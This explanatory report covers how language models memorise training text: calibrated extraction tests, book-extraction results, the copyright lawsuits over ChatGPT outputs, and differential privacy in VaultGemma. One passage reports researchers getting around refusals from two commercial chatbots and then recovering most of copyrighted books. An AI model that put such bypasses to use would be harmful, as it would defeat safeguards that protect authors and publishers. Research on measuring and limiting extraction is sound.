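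The usual version of the test uses greedy decoding, so each passage either passes or fails. This result can understate or overstate the chance that sampling reproduces the passage. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to the correct token at 49 of the 50 positions in a continuation, but at the remaining position it assigns 0.45 to the correct token and 0.55 to another. Greedy decoding will never produce the passage, although sampling will produce it in 45% of attempts. If instead the correct token is the most likely at every position but has a probability of only 0.5, greedy decoding will always produce the passage and sampling almost never will.

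The probabilistic version records the probability that the model generates the continuation, instead of a pass or a fail. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues calculate this probability for top-k sampling with k = 40, so a continuation with even one token outside the 40 most likely at its position has probability zero. A continuation has far too many near-verbatim copies to add up their probabilities one by one, so researchers calculate a lower bound on the total.

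A high score still does not establish memorisation, since the continuation may be predictable or the prompt may supply most of the information needed to produce it. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this using a published method that searches for short prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." It also worked for a statement of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. The method's success is therefore not evidence that the model memorised Gretzky's line, although it may well have.

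### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues therefore score training text and comparable unseen text in the same way, and use the unseen text to decide how high a score must be. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the candidates, which are passages that the model saw in training or may have seen.
2. Choose N controls, which are passages of the same length and format from the same kind of source that the model cannot have seen. Leaving a passage out of the training data is not enough, because the data must not contain a near copy of it either.
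3. Fix the model, the decoding rule, the prompts and the scoring method, and score every control.
4. Choose the highest acceptable rate of false positives, α, without looking at the scores. Calculate K by rounding α(N + 1) down to a whole number. The threshold is the K-th highest score among the controls.
5. Score each candidate in the same way, and treat it as memorised only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

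With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, K is 5, so a candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If a candidate is in fact unseen text of the same kind as the controls, its score is just one more draw from the same distribution. It is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. To beat the K-th highest control it must land in one of the top K places, so

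$$\Pr[\text{an unseen candidate passes}]\;\le\;\frac{K}{N+1}\;\le\;\alpha$$

The argument makes no assumptions about how the model works or how the scores are distributed. It also covers prompts that reveal the answer. If the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and no candidate passes.

The bound covers only false positives. A passage that fails the test may still be stored in the weights in a form that this prompt and decoding rule don't reveal. The bound also applies to each candidate separately, so testing 100,000 unseen passages at α = 0.1% can be expected to produce up to about 100 false positives. With N controls, the lowest usable α is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.02% for N = 5,000.

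The weakest point is the choice of controls. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The 2024 entries may be harder to predict because they concern events after the training data ends. That would make the threshold too low and overstate memorisation. If a supposedly unseen passage has a copy in the training data, its high score raises the threshold for every candidate, which understates memorisation.

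### Why longer passages are better evidence

Each Wikipedia passage had a 50-token prompt and a continuation of either 10 or 50 tokens. Under greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token continuations from its training data, but the false-positive rate calculated from the controls was 1.84%. Predictability would therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54), which a test using only training text would have counted as memorisation.

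For 50-token continuations, the match rate was 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for controls. Only one control matched, and it turned out to have a copy in the training data. The longer test found about a tenth as many matches as the shorter one, but the presence of the passage in the training data could explain almost all of them.

Cooper and colleagues measure memorisation using the probability of a continuation instead of greedy decoding. Their calibrated memorisation rate is the share of training passages whose continuation has a probability above a threshold, minus the false-positive rate. With false positives at about 0.1%, the rate was 1.06% for 10-token continuations and 2.64% for 50-token ones. The longer continuations have the higher rate, the reverse of the order under greedy decoding, because the thresholds are so different. A 10-token continuation needed a probability above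 0.95 to count, because the model also gave a few unseen continuations a probability near 1. For 50 tokens, the threshold was 0.0000089.

### Thresholds for whole books

A single book offers no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues scored all of it. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and four books from Books3, a collection in its training data. They paired each book with a newer one by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They moved a 50-token window through each book in small steps, so that the passages overlapped, and prompted the model with the 50 tokens before each passage. The highest score in the newer book became the threshold for the older one.

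The researchers first had to remove quotations from the control texts. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had certainly had the chance to memorise. After they removed such passages, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Each threshold is the upper limit on how probable the model found any passage of new prose by the same author. A 50-token passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if its tokens average about 0.38 each, and 10⁻²⁷ if they average about 0.29 (as geometric means).

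By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one window passed, so the method does not flag every book in the training data.

These results do not include a false-positive rate. Each threshold is the maximum from one control book, and another book by the same author might contain a more predictable stretch. The shares do not depend much on the exact threshold, though. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold 100,000-fold, they still counted 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4% of the three books as memorised.

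### Memorised text that sampling will not produce

A passage that a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of generating can pass the test for memorisation, but producing it with 95% probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand per second, they would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

A few uncertain tokens are enough to cause this. Suppose a model gives 40 of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other ten, where the author chose an unusual word, a probability of 0.01. The whole passage then has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻²¹. That is higher than the probability of any of the unseen prose, so the model has learned something specific to this passage, but sampling will practically never produce it.

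Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that score above the matched threshold and that a fixed procedure will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, they found that 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, and at least 18.7% with up to five token edits per passage. A 50-token passage needs an average token probability of about 0.81 to have a 95% chance of appearing word for word within that limit. More than half the book falls between that level and the threshold of 0.38, where the model has memorised the text but has less than a 95% chance of producing it in 100,000 attempts.

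These probabilities are a better measure of accidental copying than of deliberate extraction. They hold for one type of prompt, and a different prompt might make the same passage more likely. Someone with the weights can also search for likely continuations instead of sampling at random. Cooper and colleagues mention a decoding method that does this, and it can recover some low-probability passages with about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

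### How much text researchers have recovered

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, reports that in early work on OpenAI's GPT-2, Carlini and eleven co-authors checked 1,800 candidate outputs and confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text, some of it personal contact details. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was later estimated to have memorised at least 1% of its training corpus. Ahmed and colleagues cite 2025 work by Cooper and others showing that Llama 3.1 70B could generate entire memorised books nearly word for word from a short opening prompt.

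Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and many also filter the outputs. Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the token probabilities of the four systems they studied, so they measured how much of a book they could recover, counting only long, nearly verbatim stretches. They asked each system to continue a book from its opening words, but first had to get around refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

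For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the most successful runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Rijo puts the cost of the Gemini run at $2.44 and the Grok run at $8.16. Claude cost between $55 and $135 per book. The longest unbroken stretch was 9,070 words. Predictability and chance are not serious explanations for a match that long, so a matched control would add little.

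*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven books still in copyright, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised heavily, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, reproduced nearly all of two of the copyrighted books and two in the public domain. They used different settings for each system and did not look for the maximum, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the systems. The experiments took place in August and September 2025. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November, but the method still worked on some of the systems on 9 December. These percentages should not be assumed to hold for newer models, because how much a model reproduces depends on its own training data and safeguards.

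### How often copying appears in ordinary use

Extraction studies measure what a determined person can obtain, which is different from the rate at which ordinary users receive copied text. One estimate of that rate, 0.00012%, is disputed in court. It comes from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief filed in a New York federal court on 4 September 2026. The *New York Times* and other news publishers had sued OpenAI over the use of their articles, and OpenAI asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. An expert working for OpenAI searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, or about one per 830,000 conversations.

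This is much narrower than the rate at which ChatGPT reproduces its training data. The expert looked only for the works in the lawsuit, so a passage from any other newspaper, book or website did not count. The denominator includes every conversation in the sample, whatever the user asked for. OpenAI also gives no minimum length for a match in the brief, and the count could depend heavily on that length. Aerni and colleagues, for instance, count matches as short as 50 characters, less than one line of print.

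The figure is also for a product with safeguards. OpenAI removes duplicates from its training data, trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters outputs, so the models could have memorised a good deal of text even if they rarely reproduce it in conversations. Even at this low rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 instances of copying from these publishers alone.

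According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the *Times* and the Daily News group down to 0.000002% for *The Intercept*. At the lowest rate, 20 million conversations would contain less than half an instance, so that expert must have divided by a larger number, perhaps the number of individual answers. The rates are therefore not directly comparable. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI lists from these searches were 29 and 43 words long.

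A group of authors has also sued OpenAI. In that case, OpenAI (2026) reported that the expert searched the 95 million outputs in the same 20 million conversations and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances from 212 books. Twelve of the instances had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. OpenAI gives the rate as 0.00007%, which is again per conversation; the rate per output would be about 0.000015%.

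The authors' side found 31 instances in 108 million conversations. That total equals the 20 million plus the 88 million that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over in March. Those 88 million date from before OpenAI introduced its filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If the authors' experts searched both sets, copying from these books was rare even without the filter. However, the two sides may not have counted matches in the same way.

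To test what happens when users do ask about the articles, OpenAI's expert in the publishers' case sent prompts about 710 of them and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.0044%, which is 37 times the disputed figure.

Deliberate attempts recovered more. More than 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles produced 2.3% of their text on average. Experts for some of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on versions of the models that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI, they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works. In the authors' case, the longest continuous passage produced by 5.3 million prompts was 1,899 words, from *A Game of Thrones*. All these tests were on models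 from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

In a motion of 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued, or compressed them so that nobody could search them. They also alleged that it had replaced about a tenth of the conversations selected for the sample. The first version OpenAI handed over had more than 19 billion redactions, and the publishers complain that even the later version hides some of their names and web domains, which hampers searches.

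Even if the replaced tenth of the sample had contained copies a hundred times as often as the rest, the overall rate would still have been tiny, at about 0.0013%. The publishers complain that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles on the web. This matters more for their other claims than for memorisation, because text fetched from a website is not regurgitated from the model's weights. The deletions are harder to assess, because the deleted conversations could have contained more copying or less, and nobody can now search them.

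OpenAI repeated the count of 24 in a filing on 23 October 2026, and the court had not yet ruled on the publishers' claims about training, as PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) noted. While the publishers wait for a decision on the disputed sample, they are pressing their claims about outputs only against Microsoft, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026).

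## Differential privacy: limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy limits, during training, how much the finished model can depend on any one example. This limit holds for every prompt. Extraction tests can show that a model reproduces a passage, but when they fail to recover one, an untried prompt might still succeed.

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 for statistics about people. *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) uses an example to show how such statistics can reveal one person's data. A company announces that its 25 employees earn $500,000 on average, then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can now work out that Rick earns 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000. If the company had added random noise to each average, nobody could be sure how much of the change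 was due to Rick's salary. A trained model also summarizes many people's data, and it needs noise for the same reason.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one training example. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

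The probabilities come from the random choices made in training. Apart from δ, one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11 if ε = 0.1 and at most 7.4 if ε = 2. If ε and δ were both zero, the model could not depend on the data.

Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset. The value of δ must be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, because an algorithm that publishes one training example at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Replacing one example changes that algorithm's output only if the algorithm picks that example, which happens with probability 1/n.

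"Differ in one example" can mean that one dataset has an extra example, or that both have the same size but one example is replaced. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the same algorithm can have up to twice the ε under the second meaning. The first meaning is more natural for questions about copying, where we compare training with an example to training without it.

Differential privacy allows others to learn about a person from patterns that would appear without that person's data. In Vadhan's example, a study finds that smoking correlates with lung cancer, and anyone who knows that a particular person smokes can conclude that this person is at higher risk. This is not a breach, because the study would have found the same correlation without that smoker's data. Similarly, a differentially private language model can learn the alphabet because it doesn't need any single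 document to do so.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Ordinary training is not differentially private, because one unusual example can move the weights a long way. The standard private method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random batch, which each example enters with the same small probability.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch. This vector shows how the example would change every weight.
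3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the expected batch size B.
5. Update the weights with the result.

Steps 3 and 4 produce the vector

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\sigma C z\right)$$

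where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, the entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the amount of noise. If C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping ensures that removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so the developer knows how large a change the noise has to hide. Clipping without noise gives no guarantee, for the same reason that the exact average salary gave Rick away.

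Each training step reveals a little about the examples in its batch, so the developer must add up the privacy losses. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing a budget among the parts of a system. In the simplest rule, k steps that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. This usually overestimates the loss because, as Vadhan explains, some steps produce evidence that a given example was in the data and others produce evidence that it was not, and the two partly cancel. For small ε, the total grows roughly with the square root of k, in exchange for a slightly larger δ. Developers use a program called a privacy accountant to calculate a tighter total.

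Much of the privacy protection in VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025, comes from the random choice of batches. The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) gives 100,000 training steps, an expected batch size of 517,989 and σ = 0.614. In the direction of a single example's gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.614C, which is less than the example's largest possible contribution, C. This noise would not hide the example well from an observer who knew that it was in the batch. However, the training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch and took part in about four of the 100,000 steps.

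The model can learn only if batches are large. Across a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 19,000C. Half a million gradients that all pointed the same way would add up to more than 500,000C, but a few thousand would be lost in the noise. In Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore recommend a much smaller model and much larger batches than developers would choose without privacy.

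### Why later queries do not weaken the guarantee

Suppose someone runs any procedure on the finished model, such as sending it a million prompts and searching the answers for a passage. If the procedure is deterministic, it succeeds exactly when training has produced a model in the set S of models on which it succeeds, so the definition already bounds the probability of success. The same bound holds for a randomised procedure, because it is a random choice among deterministic ones.

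This property, known as post-processing, means that a developer can answer any number of queries, fine-tune the model on other data or publish the weights without increasing ε or δ for the original examples. Fioretto and colleagues call the protection future-proof because it holds against attacks not yet invented and attackers with unlimited computing power. It also holds when the prompt contains half of the passage that the attacker wants, in which case the comparison is with a model trained without the passage and given the same prompt.

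The guarantee holds only if the procedure does not use the training data again. If a chatbot looks up a training document on the web and quotes it, or if its developer fine-tunes it on that document without adding noise, the original guarantee does not cover the result.

### From ε to the probability of regurgitation

Suppose one training example contains a secret code, drawn at random from 10⁹ equally likely strings, and nothing else in the data depends on it. A model trained without that example can only guess, so it outputs the code in one attempt with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹. If the training algorithm is private with ε = 2, including the example raises the limit to

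$$e^{2}\times10^{-9}+\delta\;\approx\;7.4\times10^{-9}+\delta$$

With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the limit is about one in 130 million. A million attempts raise the chance of a lucky guess to at most 0.001, so the limit becomes 0.0074 plus δ. δ is added only once because all the attempts use the same trained model.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the code occurs in several examples. To compare a dataset with k copies to one with none, we can remove the copies one at a time and apply the definition at each step. This gives a bound known as group privacy:

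$$\Pr[\text{output the code}]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}p_0+\big(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big)\,\delta$$

Here p₀ is the probability for a model trained without any of the copies. For the secret code, with ε = 2 and VaultGemma's δ, the bound grows as follows:

| Copies in the training data | Factor on the baseline | Bound for one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3 | 400 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
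| 5 | 22,000 | 0.000022 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 0.0012 |
| 10 | 490 million | 0.49 |
| 11 | 3.6 billion | above 1 |

At ten copies, the factor e²⁰ contributes about 0.49 to the bound, and the δ term adds 0.008. A limit of about one in two on the chance of revealing a nine-digit secret is almost useless, and from eleven copies on the bound exceeds one, so it no longer limits that chance. Vadhan's simpler version of the formula, which replaces the sum with k·e^(kε), puts the bound above one even at ten copies. These are upper limits, so a private model might never output a code that occurs ten times, but the theorem does not rule out that it will.

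For a long passage, δ matters more than ε. In the comparison with newer books by the same authors, Llama 3.1 70B gave no 50-token passage of unseen prose a probability above 10⁻²¹. If p₀ is that small, multiplying it by 7.4 makes no practical difference, and the bound for a single copy is about δ, or one in nine billion. The bound is still under 1% with ten copies, but with thirteen the δ term exceeds one and the bound is useless. For predictable text, such as the months of the year, p₀ is close to one, so differential privacy places no useful limit on the probability of generating it.

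### What VaultGemma guarantees

At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open-weight model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a language model processes most of its data. Developers more often apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. The VaultGemma Team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the existing model may already have memorised personal information, and private fine-tuning does not remove it.

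VaultGemma's guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where one example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. This δ is not small by Vadhan's standard, because it exceeds 1/n, which is about 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 12.7 billion sequences. An algorithm that published one random sequence word for word would have a smaller δ. But DP-SGD does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. The same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

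Sinha and McKenna say that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's response to any query will be "statistically similar" to that of a model that never trained on the sequence. That description is generous for ε = 2, which would allow the probability of an answer to rise from 10% to 74%. The guarantee is much more reassuring for outputs that would otherwise be extremely unlikely, such as a long passage or a secret code.

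The VaultGemma Team ran the standard memorisation test on about a million passages from the training data, prompting the model with 50 tokens and comparing the next 50 it generated with the original text. They found no exact matches and no matches within an edit distance of 10%, whereas every non-private Gemma model showed some memorisation. The newer Gemma models showed less than the older ones, but VaultGemma used the older training recipe, so improvements in the recipe cannot explain its result.

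Finding no matches in a million passages is good evidence that copying is rare, but it is also consistent with a true rate of up to about three per million, or nearly 40,000 of the model's training sequences. The test also used only one kind of prompt. VaultGemma is a weaker model than its non-private counterparts, which by itself makes it less likely to reproduce 50 tokens in a row.

The technical report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages:

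| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The drop in accuracy on trivia questions fits the theory that models must memorise rare material to answer questions about it accurately, since many of the answers probably occur in few documents. But privacy may not be the only cause of the drop, because Gemma 3 is also a newer generation.

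*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of factual claims in the models' own writing that were correct. On topics in artificial intelligence, an average of 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, hardly better than GPT-2's 39.1% and well below Gemma 3's 50.4%. A private model may therefore be less likely to repeat a training document but more likely to say something false. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proved that some loss of efficiency is unavoidable even in theory, because private generators of new strings can need more examples than non-private ones.

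VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released model with fully private pretraining. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports private fine-tuning of models with many billions of parameters, but its example of private pretraining is VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) also uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model.

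### Duplicates, shared facts and long works

VaultGemma's guarantee treats two copies of a sequence as two separate examples. The developers sampled some sources more often than others, so a single document could appear up to seven times in the training data. For a secret code in a document that appears seven times, the bound rises from 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.0012. Further copies on other web pages would raise it again, even if they were inexact, as long as they contained the code. This is a serious limitation because duplication is one of the main causes of memorisation, so differential privacy guarantees little or nothing for the passages that an ordinary model is most likely to repeat.

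A fact can also appear in many documents that share no wording. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma will generally be able to provide a fact that many sequences contain. This is desirable for the capital of France, but the model could also provide a private person's address if fifty websites list it. One remedy is to treat all of one person's data as a single example, which Sinha and McKenna consider better when developers can tell whose data is whose. Web pages seldom make that clear, and a person's address may appear on pages that other people wrote.

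Books raise a similar difficulty. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, and for a group of that size the factor on the baseline is e¹⁹⁶, which is too large to give the novel as a whole a useful guarantee. The wording still has some protection if a page, say page 200, lies within one sequence and occurs nowhere else. The bound for a single example then applies to that page, and therefore to any copy of the entire novel, which would have to include it. The baseline for this bound is a model trained on all the other pages, which could hardly guess the exact wording of page 200. But it could learn the characters, the plot and the author's style from the rest of the book. The guarantee therefore limits copying of the text on individual pages, but not use of anything the pages have in common.

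### Whether privacy can stand in for copyright

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy. According to Cohen, they consider such guarantees both too strict and too lenient.

Differential privacy is too strict a standard for copyright because copyright permits a great deal of copying. Anyone may reproduce a work whose copyright has expired, use the facts and ideas in a protected work, or quote from it where the law allows. Differential privacy limits the influence of every example alike, so a private model would be unlikely to learn a nineteenth-century poem that survives on a single web page, even though the poem's copyright has expired. It can also forbid things that harm no author. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, give the example of a model whose weights encode the entire training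 set but which never outputs anything similar to a protected work. Such a model may not violate copyright, even though it completely violates differential privacy.

The guarantees are too lenient when the same protected expression occurs in many training examples. A song's chorus may appear on thousands of lyrics sites and in reviews and parodies. Removing one of these pages would hardly change the model, so a differentially private model could still reproduce the chorus. Characters are even harder to protect, because a model can learn what Super Mario looks like from many pictures without depending much on any of them. Haviv and colleagues, four of whom wrote the earlier critique, generated pictures of Mario that, to their knowledge, match no training image but could still infringe the copyright in the character.

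Cohen agrees with both objections and replies that nobody should try to replace copyright law with a formula. The narrower aim is to find conditions that are sufficient to prevent copying. A condition can serve this purpose even if it is too strict, though with some loss of usefulness, but not if it is too lenient. The task is therefore to deal with works whose expression occurs in several examples.

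Cohen's solution is to require a "golden" dataset, in which, for each copyrighted work, at most one item is the work itself or derives from it. A golden dataset could contain the cover of the Beatles' album *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is not under copyright. Removing a copyrighted work and everything derived from it therefore removes at most one example, so the datasets before and after removal are neighbours and the factor is e^ε instead of e^(kε).

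The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outcomes, so the bound applies to all outputs that a court would consider substantially similar to the work, including paraphrases and recognisable characters as well as exact copies. Cohen uses this to prove a theorem about users who would be unlikely to copy if the model had never trained on the work.

Golden data is much harder to produce than deduplicated data. Two book reviews may share no sentences and still both derive from a novel that is not in the dataset. Deciding whether they do requires legal judgement and knowledge of the novel. Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items feasible but expensive, and one large enough to pretrain a general-purpose model hopeless. Suppliers could help by recording what each item derives from, or by commissioning new works. An imperfect dataset would still have some value,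 because the bound still holds for every work that meets the condition.

Fine-tuning is the most plausible use, since tens of thousands of examples can be enough even with differential privacy. But the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data. If the underlying model had already memorised *Harry Potter* during ordinary pretraining, private fine-tuning on golden data would not limit its reproduction of the book.

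## The chance of matching a training example by accident

Differential privacy bounds start from the probability that a model trained without an example would produce it by chance. If a program picks its outputs at random from a large enough set, a simple counting argument limits that probability.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose a program draws an output Y uniformly from N different possibilities, without looking at the n training examples. At most n of the possibilities are training examples, and each has probability 1/N. If T is the set of training examples, then

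$$\Pr[Y\in T]\;\le\;\frac{n}{N}$$

The two sides are equal if the examples all differ and all lie among the N possibilities. The bound of n/N holds wherever the examples came from, even if someone chose them to maximize the chance of a match, provided they chose before seeing the result of the draw.

The program may use the examples to decide which possibilities to draw from, as long as it doesn't use them in the draw itself. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses n examples to choose a language, meaning a set of strings, and then picks one of its first 2ⁿ strings at random. Whichever language it chooses, at most n of those strings are examples, so it repeats one with probability at most n·2⁻ⁿ. For 100 examples, this bound is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

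### When some outputs are likelier than others

Most generators do not draw uniformly. If q(y) is the probability of output y, the chance of a match is the sum of q over the training examples. That sum has at most n terms, none larger than the largest output probability:

$$\Pr[Y\in T]\;\le\;n\,\max_y q(y)\;=\;n\cdot 2^{-H_{\min}},\qquad H_{\min}=-\log_2\max_y q(y)$$

H_min is the min-entropy of the output. Cryptographers use it because it corresponds to the difficulty of guessing the most likely value, as the guide *How Random is Your RNG?* explains. The American standards for random number generators also use it to measure unpredictability, according to *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series* (Buller, Kaufer and colleagues, 2023). A uniform draw from N possibilities has a min-entropy of log₂ N bits, which gives n/N again.

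Having a huge number of possible outputs does not prevent copying if one of them is likely. Suppose a program outputs one sentence half the time and otherwise draws uniformly from 2²⁰⁰ other strings. Its Shannon entropy, the average of −log₂ q(y) over the outputs, is 101 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit. If the sentence is in the training data, each output has at least a 50% chance of being a copy.

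Slides from Sandia National Laboratories give a milder example, a sequence of 128 coin flips in which each coin lands heads with probability 3/4. There are 2¹²⁸ possible sequences, but the most likely one, all heads, has probability (3/4)¹²⁸, so the min-entropy is 53.1 bits. With a billion training sequences, the bound is about 10⁻⁷. For fair coins it would be 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

The min-entropy bound can be loose because it treats every training example as if it were as likely as the most likely output. For the biased coins, the worst training set consists of the billion most likely sequences, which have at most six tails each. Their probabilities add up to about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 1/450 of the bound. But calculating that sum requires knowing the whole distribution, while the bound requires only the largest probability.

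### A billion training examples

Suppose there are a billion training examples and a developer wants each output to match one with probability at most 10⁻¹². Setting n/N = 10⁻¹² gives N = 10²¹, or about 70 bits.

A system may produce many outputs, so the developer also needs a limit for all of them together. The expected number of matches among m outputs is the sum of their individual match probabilities, which is at most mn/N. The probability of at least one match cannot exceed this expected number. This argument, known as the union bound, requires each output to be drawn without regard to the training examples, but the outputs can depend on one another. With N = 10²¹, ten billion outputs have at most 0.01 expected matches, and therefore at most a 1% chance of any match.

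| Min-entropy of each output | Limit on the chance of a match | Limit on expected matches in ten billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 0.0009 | 9.1 million |
| 50 bits | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,900 |
| 60 bits | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.7 |
| 70 bits | 8.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0085 |
| 100 bits | 7.9 × 10⁻²² | 7.9 × 10⁻¹² |

Each additional bit halves the limit, so doubling the number of examples costs only one bit.

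These figures are for whole outputs matching whole examples. If a copied passage can begin anywhere in a document, n must count every passage of the chosen length. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains nearly 15 trillion overlapping passages of 50 tokens, and an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 951. Keeping the chance of any 50-token match below 10⁻¹² per answer would take about 94 bits of min-entropy in each 50-token passage of the answer.

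### Repeats among the outputs

The birthday problem gives the chance that any two outputs are the same, not the chance that an output matches a training example. In a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 51%, but the chance that anyone was born on 1 May is about 6%. Matching a training example is like the second case, but with n dates instead of one.

Among m outputs there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. If the program draws each output uniformly and independently, the two outputs in any pair are equal with probability 1/N, so the expected number of equal pairs is about m²/(2N). For ten billion outputs and N = 10²¹, that is 0.05, five times the expected number of matches with the training data. The program would have to draw about 37 billion outputs to have an even chance of repeating itself, and about 690 billion to have an even chance of matching one of the billion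 training examples.

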